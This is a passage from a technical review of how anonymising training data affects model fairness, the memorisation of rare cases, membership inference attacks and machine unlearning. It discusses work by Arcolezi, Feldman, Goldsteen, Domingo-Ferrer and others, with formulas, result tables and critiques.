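Arcolezi and colleagues tested whether anonymisation widens the gaps between men and women and between racial groups. Two of their measures apply to any model that predicts a favourable outcome (ŷ = 1) or an unfavourable one (ŷ = 0) for members of groups A and B:

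gap in positive predictions = P(ŷ = 1 | A) − P(ŷ = 1 | B);

equalised-odds gap = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, A) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, B).

The gap in positive predictions is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts the favourable outcome. The equalised-odds gap is the same difference among only the people whose true outcome is favourable. Equalised odds normally requires equal false-positive rates too, and Arcolezi and colleagues describe it that way, but their formula omits those rates. A third measure is the difference in accuracy between the groups.

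The experiments used three datasets. Two contain American census data. One is a version of Adult with 45,849 people, and the other is a tenth of the 1.6 million records in ACSIncome. The outcome in both was whether a person's income was above the median. The third dataset, Compas, covers 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the outcome was whether a risk-assessment tool had scored the defendant above 3 out of 10.

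To simulate a worst case, Arcolezi and colleagues treated every feature as a quasi-identifier, including gender and race. They coarsened the data for values of m up to 100 and let the software delete up to 20% of the records, because it could not reach the higher values of m with a limit of 15% or less. On Adult, this meant it could delete more than 7,000 training records. They trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 80% of each dataset, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 40 runs.

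### Wider gaps between men and women

On Adult, the gaps between men and women grew sharply:

| Measure | Original data | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.2 | nearly 0.8 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.38 | about 0.68 |

The gaps between racial groups on Adult widened only slightly, and only for some values of m. On Compas and ACSIncome, at least two of the three measures worsened for both gender and race. The pattern was similar with random forests, neural networks and another boosted-tree method.

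Arcolezi and colleagues found that anonymisation can worsen such measures "by up to fourfold", as they write in the abstract of the published version. In the preprint's abstract, they mistakenly wrote "by up to four orders of magnitude", or 10,000 times. A gap that starts at 0.2 can grow at most fivefold, because it cannot exceed 1.

Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to coarsening and deletion, which distort the relationships between group membership, the other features and the outcome. One likely mechanism is that the model relies more on gender as other columns lose detail. Suppose 60% of the men and 30% of the women in a dataset have high incomes. If coarsening removes everything except gender, the most accurate model predicts a high income for every man and a low one for every woman. It identifies all the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women, so both gaps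 equal 1. But it is right about 70% of the women and only 60% of the men, so it appears to work better for women when judged by overall accuracy.

This mechanism can operate even when the affected group is large. Women make up about a third of the Adult dataset, so a minimum group size of 100 would not force them into groups with men. The audit therefore shows that coarsening can greatly widen gaps between large groups, but it does not test the effect on people with very rare characteristics. It also reports gaps without each group's rates, so a wider gap could partly reflect better recognition of high-earning men.

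### Why similar people received more similar predictions

Arcolezi and colleagues also measured individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people alike. One score compares each person's prediction with those of their 100 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. A score of zero means the predictions are identical. The score improved as m rose and was almost zero once m reached 10.

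The improvement comes largely from the coarsening itself. If a 31-year-old and a 39-year-old both appear as "30–39" and match on everything else, the model has to give them the same prediction. The score does not measure whether they were similar before anonymisation. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would get a perfect score, even if it served some of them badly. Arcolezi and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement may not reflect fairer treatment and that companies could use such scores to make an unfair model look fair. They recommend checking individual cases.

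A second score, based on whether neighbours receive exactly the same prediction, also fell. They interpret this as an improvement, but their printed formula counts agreements, so a lower value would mean less consistency. The formula is probably a misprint. Results were mixed for a third score, which measures the largest change in prediction relative to the distance between two people. On Adult, it became worse under m-anonymity for m between 2 and 50 but improved under l-diversity.

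### Deletion, dataset size and choice of parameters

In a further test with m = 10, Arcolezi and colleagues raised the limit on deleted records from 10% to 50%. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved slightly. The gaps between racial groups on Adult narrowed a little at moderate limits, but on ACSIncome they stayed the same or widened. Similar people received less similar predictions, which the researchers attribute to the loss of close neighbours. Another possible reason is that deleting unusual records lets the software coarsen the remaining ones less, so fewer people look identical.

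They did not report who was deleted, which makes the stable accuracy harder to interpret. If the software removes people with rare characteristics from the training data, the model has no examples of them. If it also removes them from the test data, the results leave out the model's errors on them.

Anonymisation widened the gaps by similar amounts across samples of 10% to 100% of each dataset. A given m restricts large datasets less, but the software chose one level of detail for each whole column, so a large cluster of similar people could not keep finer detail than a sparse one. Methods that form groups locally, such as MDAV, might benefit more from additional data.

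Arcolezi and colleagues recommend moderate settings, such as m = 10 and t = 0.5 for t-closeness, and caution when deleting records. They also advise against splitting a numerical outcome at its median, because the gaps were largest for cut-offs near the middle. This last recommendation is weaker, because an extreme cut-off can reduce the gap without making the model any fairer. For example, if a model predicts a high income for only 10% of people, the gap in the rate of positive predictions between two equally large groups cannot exceed 0.2. Moving the cut-off also changes what the model predicts.

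Other researchers build fairness into the anonymisation. In *Fair and Private Data Preprocessing through Microaggregation*, González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues form the groups with both privacy and fairness in mind. In *SafeGen*, Cinquini et al. (2025) combine privacy and fairness constraints in one search for synthetic records, and report that this works significantly better than handling each separately. Their method preserved or improved the fairness of the datasets on several benchmarks, but this does not guarantee that a model trained on them will be accurate for small groups.

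### Feldman's case for memorising single examples

The loss for rare people also has a theoretical explanation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model may have to memorise the outcomes of single training cases to predict as well as possible. He defined memorisation as the difference that a person's own record makes to the prediction for them:

mem = P(correct for person i, trained with i) − P(correct for person i, trained without i).

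Feldman describes a population as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as species in photographs of birds. In a "long-tailed" population, many subpopulations are rare but together make up a substantial share, so a training set contains only one example from many of them.

In a hypothetical example, a learner has 1,000 training cases. Half the population belongs to 500 subpopulations that each contain one person in a thousand, and the other half belongs to 500,000 subpopulations that each contain one in a million. On average, about 184 of the larger subpopulations and 500 of the smaller ones appear exactly once in the training data. Memorising the outcomes for those 184 helps with 18.4% of future cases, while memorising the other 500 helps with only 0.05%. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds of case, so it has to memorise all 684 outcomes to get the benefit.

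If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, each single example that the model fails to fit adds

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

to the expected error. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in n cases. Feldman calculated it for 50,000 cases and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of cases are then the only example of their subpopulation. With ten possible outcomes, a model that does no better than chance on them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

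Limits on memorisation cost more for groups that are smaller or more varied. Feldman compared three groups, again with Zipf frequencies and ten outcomes, when no record could raise the chance of a correct prediction for its own case by more than 50 percentage points:

| Training cases in the group | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
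| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Label differential privacy with ε of about 1.8 would have the same cost.

The argument assumes that the learner does not know in advance which subpopulations are common, and that a substantial share of the population belongs to subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n. Without such subpopulations, the loss of accuracy is negligible. The argument also assumes that everyone in a subpopulation has the same true outcome, that the learner cannot infer this outcome from other subpopulations, and that learning one member's outcome changes the predictions for the others. Some recorded outcomes can be wrong, but each must still be more likely to be correct than any alternative.

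### Averaged features with exact outcomes

Look-alike clustering leaves outcomes exact, so a model can still memorise them. This improves predictions for new people only if the model can also identify those of the same rare type. Suppose one of the bank's training customers is retired, with a low income and very large savings, and never misses a payment. If age stays exact, the model can associate her age with her outcome and apply that outcome to other retired customers. But if only her savings distinguish her and the bank replaces them with the average of ten people, a new customer with equally large savings resembles nobody in the training data.

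If the data holder averages or coarsens every feature, the model has to give all m people in a group the same prediction. A rare person's outcome is then at most 1/m of the evidence about the group, so the model can fit that outcome only if most of the others share it.

Feldman's theorem does not cover altered features, so this argument extends his reasoning and does not give a figure for the loss. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) describes a related result about features. Brown and colleagues proved that when a population has many yes-or-no features, a model can learn to recognise a cluster from one example only by storing a large part of that example's features, most of them irrelevant to the task. Replacing features with group averages removes this kind of detail.

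The argument is weaker for noisy outcomes. People with the same age, education and occupation often have different incomes, so one person's income is a poor predictor of a similar person's. A model that memorises it is mostly overfitting. When averaging improves predictions, it does so by preventing this overfitting. Averaging reduces accuracy most for people with rare features whose outcomes the model could predict after training on someone similar.

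### Later tests of the memorisation argument

In follow-up work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that image classifiers memorised both mislabelled pictures and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing the memorised pictures from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. Many of them resembled a test picture that the model classified much less reliably after the removal. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks and also found that the most memorised examples tended to be atypical. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

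Memorisation can also do harm. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network may learn a misleading shortcut that works for most training cases and memorise the exceptions. It then predicts poorly for new people to whom the shortcut does not apply. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

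Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave each training image a random label and added a component to the network to predict it. Because the labels were random, the component could succeed only if the network had retained details of individual images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs, it predicted roughly 70% of the labels. They then penalised the network for retaining such details.

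The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet data by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. It did not help on small subsets of ImageNet, and it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset. On a version of ImageNet where many classes had few training images, the network could no longer predict those classes correctly. Removing individual detail can therefore improve average accuracy when data are plentiful while making predictions useless for rare cases.

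Feldman suggests using weaker regularisation or weaker privacy protection for the subgroups that lose the most accuracy, if the gain justifies the added risk. For the bank's five high earners, this could mean lowering m from 10 to 5. They would then form their own group and the model could learn from their real income, but their group average of 80 would reveal exactly what each earns.

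## What a model trained on anonymised data can still reveal

Besides affecting accuracy, memorisation can let a model reveal something about a person in its training data. A data holder can reduce this risk by training on anonymised data and releasing only the finished model. The remaining risk depends on what the anonymised table still exposes and whether training ever uses raw data.

### The post-processing argument

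Suppose the bank trains a model on its anonymised table and on nothing else. Anyone who had the table could train the same model, so any attack on the model is also open to someone with the table. The model therefore cannot reveal more than the table does. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) gives this as an inequality. If the original data X affect the model M only through the table T, then

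J(X; T) ≥ J(X; M),

where J measures how much the second item reveals about the first.

The argument works only for privacy measures that satisfy this inequality. The 1998 definition of m-anonymity does not, because deleting rows from an m-anonymous table can leave one that is no longer m-anonymous. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) calls this a "syntactic" violation. A one-in-m bound on correct matches does carry over from the table to the model, because someone with only the model can't do better than someone with the table.

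The model can still reveal any value that the table leaves exact. Suppose the bank trains a model on its look-alike table, and the model predicts each person's spending from the most similar customer in that table. A neighbour who enters Ana's age and postcode gets back 15, her exact spending.

Anonymising the training data also does not protect the people the model later makes predictions about. If the model takes raw inputs, whoever runs it sees Gita's real income. And if the bank uses raw records to choose the model's settings, the model depends on those records as well as on the anonymised table.

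### Membership inference and overfitting

Francis and Wagner, and the EDPB in its draft guidelines, ask whether an inference about someone still works without their record. Membership inference looks for signs that the record changed a model's behaviour. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions differ between its training cases and other cases. They showed that models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable, and their tests included hospital discharge records. According to Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, membership inference is often the only plausible attack on a model that outsiders can query but not inspect.

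The attack is easiest when a model overfits. Suppose a model is right about a share p₀ of its training cases and p₁ of new cases, and an attacker guesses that someone was in the training data whenever the model is right about them. If members and non-members are equally common, the attacker's accuracy is

½p₀ + ½(1 − p₁) = (1 + g)/2, where g = p₀ − p₁.

If a model is 98% accurate on its training cases and 83% accurate on new ones, an attacker can tell whether a case was in the training data with 57.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, proved that an attacker who knows only the model's two accuracies and whether each prediction is right cannot do better. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*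 (2026) reports the same link between overfitting and attack success across datasets, model types and training methods.

Regularisation can therefore improve privacy and accuracy together, and so can averaging when it prevents overfitting. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, measured this on a neural network trained on shopping records. They report the attack's AUC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing:

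| Training | Accuracy on new cases | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 0.573 |
| Moderate regularisation | 88.4% | 0.522 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2.38 | 61.2% | 0.504 |

Regularisation doesn't protect everyone equally. Khalil and colleagues also trained an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new pictures, and the attack still had an AUC of 0.56. The most exposed pictures were unusual for their class. Regularisation sets no limit on how well other attacks might do, whereas differential privacy does, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) points out.

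### Groups built around a model's predictions

Goldsteen and colleagues tested in 2020 whether anonymised training data can defend against these attacks. Their method uses an existing model to decide which differences between people to preserve:

1. Train a model on the raw data and record its predictions.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions, with at least m people at the end of every branch.
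3. Treat the people at the end of each branch as a group, and give them all the quasi-identifier values of one real member. This representative is the person closest to the group's median among those with its most common label.
4. Retrain the original type of model on the altered data.

On census and loan data, with values of m up to 1,000, the retrained models were more accurate than models trained on groups from Mondrian and two other general-purpose methods. Guiding the tree with the model's predictions instead of true outcomes gave very similar results for decision trees and random forests, and slightly better results for neural networks.

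For the attack tests, Goldsteen and colleagues treated all 12 attributes of Adult as quasi-identifiers, but only 18 of the 43 in the loan data. They gave the attacker part of the training data. The table shows some of the results:

| Data and model | Protection | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | None | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| | m = 50 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
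| | ε = 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Adult, neural network | None | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| | m = 50 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| | ε = 2.11 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Loans, random forest | None | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| | m = 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| | ε = 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Loans, neural network | None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| | m = 200 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| | ε = 3.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

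Grouping removed most of the attacker's advantage, and the random forests lost no accuracy at these settings. The neural network's accuracy on Adult fell from 0.89 to 0.81, while predicting a low income for everyone would score about 0.76. Goldsteen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as very low, which isn't true in this case. Differentially private training did slightly better here.

On the loan data, grouping was 5 to 11 points more accurate than differential privacy. The comparison favours grouping, because it left 25 attributes exact while differential privacy covers the whole record. The random forest's results are hard to reconcile. With training and test accuracies of 1.00 and 0.92, guessing that a record was in the training set whenever the model predicts it correctly should succeed 54% of the time, but the reported attack succeeded only 51%. Either the training accuracy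 refers to the altered records, or the attack missed a signal that this simple rule uses.

The method can also protect sensitive inputs. In a test on nursery-school applications, an attacker tried to infer a family's social circumstances from a decision tree. With m = 100, the attack's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.56, while the tree's own accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.74. But on Purchase100, a high-dimensional shopping dataset, the model's accuracy was at most 24% even with groups of two, compared with 42% under differential privacy and 66% on the raw data. Aggarwal's argument about high-dimensional data predicts this kind of failure.

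Replacing the values of everyone in a group with one member's real values creates a risk that averaging mostly avoids. Suppose Ana's combination of quasi-identifiers is unique in the population and appears in the altered table. An outsider then knows that Ana is in the data and that she is her group's representative. The outsider also knows, from the rule for choosing representatives, that she has the group's most common label.

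Some groups in the experiments may also have been smaller than the stated minimum of m people. The experiments built the tree from 40% of the records and used it to group a different 40%, so a branch with at least m people in the first set could have fewer in the second.

These results are not enough to establish Goldsteen and colleagues' conclusion that the retrained model contains no personal data and that its owner can share it freely. The EDPB (2024) says regulators should assess such claims case by case, because models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

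### What later attacks changed

An attacker who identified 1% of the members with certainty and guessed about everyone else would have an average accuracy of 50.25%, which rounds to the 0.50 in the table. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that attacks work much better when they judge each record by its own standard, since some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Goldsteen and colleagues did not run such an attack. Grouping changes unusual records the most, so it may protect the people most at risk, but the average accuracies they reported cannot confirm this.

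Some newer models never train on the private records and only use them as examples when making a prediction. *TabPATE* (2026) reports that these models can also leak membership, that is, whether a particular record was among those examples.

Other recent work suggests that researchers have overstated the threat. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, point out that most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members. If only a share p of the candidates are members, the share of positive guesses that are correct is

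p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of members that the attack flags and FPR the share of non-members. One of the attacks by Shokri and colleagues flagged 99% of members and 3% of non-members. Its positive guesses were 97% correct in a balanced test but would be only 78% correct if one candidate in ten were a member.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in the training data. None was both reliable and computationally practical against a model that had competitive accuracy and did not overfit. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports similar limits for LiRA, a leading attack. LiRA's advantage shrank on well-regularised models, and repeated runs often identified different records as the most exposed.

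Jebreel and colleagues also argue that knowing someone was in the training data rarely reveals a sensitive value with certainty. An attacker who knows only part of a person's record may confuse them with a similar person outside the dataset. This protects people less when the attacker has the full record, or when membership itself is sensitive, as in a model trained only on cancer patients. An attacker may also not need certainty, since an insurer could act on a 78% chance.

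### Unlearning from an anonymised starting point

Anonymised training data can also help a company that has to delete someone's data. Under the GDPR's right to be forgotten, people can ask for this even after a company has trained a model on their records. Retraining without those records is slow, so researchers look for cheaper ways to remove their influence, known as machine unlearning. The same three researchers, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, propose to prepare for such requests in advance:

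1. Anonymise the training data and train a base model on the result.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the raw data, meaning that training continues briefly from where it stopped, and put this copy into use.
3. When someone asks for deletion, discard the copy in use, return to the base model and fine-tune it on the remaining raw records.

In the main version, MDAV forms groups of at least m records, and the data holder shuffles each feature's values within the groups instead of averaging them. Another version adds noise for differential privacy.

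Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the records from each of four datasets. With m = 30, neural networks and five fine-tuning passes over the data, the results were:

| Dataset | Score after full retraining | Score after returning to the base model | Attack AUC after deletion | Seconds, full retraining | Seconds, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.498 | 18.0 | 1.2 |
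| Heart disease | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0.502 | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| Credit | 81.4 | 81.3 | 0.500 | 52.5 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 94.3 | 85.4 | 0.474 | 417 | 24 |

The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the credit data, where they are the model's AUC times 100. The method preserved accuracy on the three tables but lost 9 points on the images. It was still much more accurate on the images than a competing method that adds noise to the model itself, which scored 45.9% with the same number of passes. Preparing the data and training the base model take extra time, but by the reported times, the method takes less time overall from the first deletion request for the tables and from the second for the images.

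Most of the final accuracy may come from the raw data. In the version with differential privacy, the image model scored 20% before fine-tuning, 83% after five passes and 93% after fifty. A new model trained for only five passes would show how much starting with anonymised data contributes, but the baselines did not include one.

Larger groups also made the base model less accurate. On the heart data, with boosted trees and no fine-tuning, accuracy fell from about 71% at m = 3 to 62% at m = 1,000. The attack's AUC was 0.65 for a model trained on raw data, 0.53 at m = 3 and about 0.50 at m = 30. Above m = 30, larger groups reduced accuracy without making this attack any less successful, though they still lowered the one-in-m limit on the chance of re-identification.

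After a deletion, the guarantee covers only the people whose records the company removed. Everyone else has no formal protection, because the company used their raw data in the fine-tuning. Before the first deletion request, no one has formal protection. On the Adult dataset, the model in use still had a lower attack AUC than an ordinary model (0.515 against 0.555), perhaps because five passes over the raw data leave less opportunity to overfit. The guarantee also doesn't hold against attackers who kept access to the earlier model.

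Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues prove their result by post-processing, assuming that attackers know of no dependencies between the deleted and remaining records. With shuffled data, the grouping creates such a dependency. Suppose the bank shuffles the ages of Ana (31), Ben (34) and Chloe (38), and Chloe then asks the bank to delete her record. The new model depends on the shuffled ages and on Ana's and Ben's real ones. Someone with both sets of ages could work out Chloe's by elimination, just as group members can recover a value from an average. An attacker who can only query the model has far less information, but the one-in-m guarantee doesn't follow from post-processing alone.

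Adding noise to each record separately avoids this problem. But in the experiments on tables, both versions left the outcomes unchanged, so the base model could still retain a deleted person's diagnosis or credit problems. The stated ε does not cover these outcomes.

The attack results are reassuring, but they cannot fill these gaps. An AUC near 0.50 shows that one attack failed on randomly chosen records. If membership attacks are as weak as the same researchers argue in their review, this failure is limited evidence that the model retains no information about individuals.
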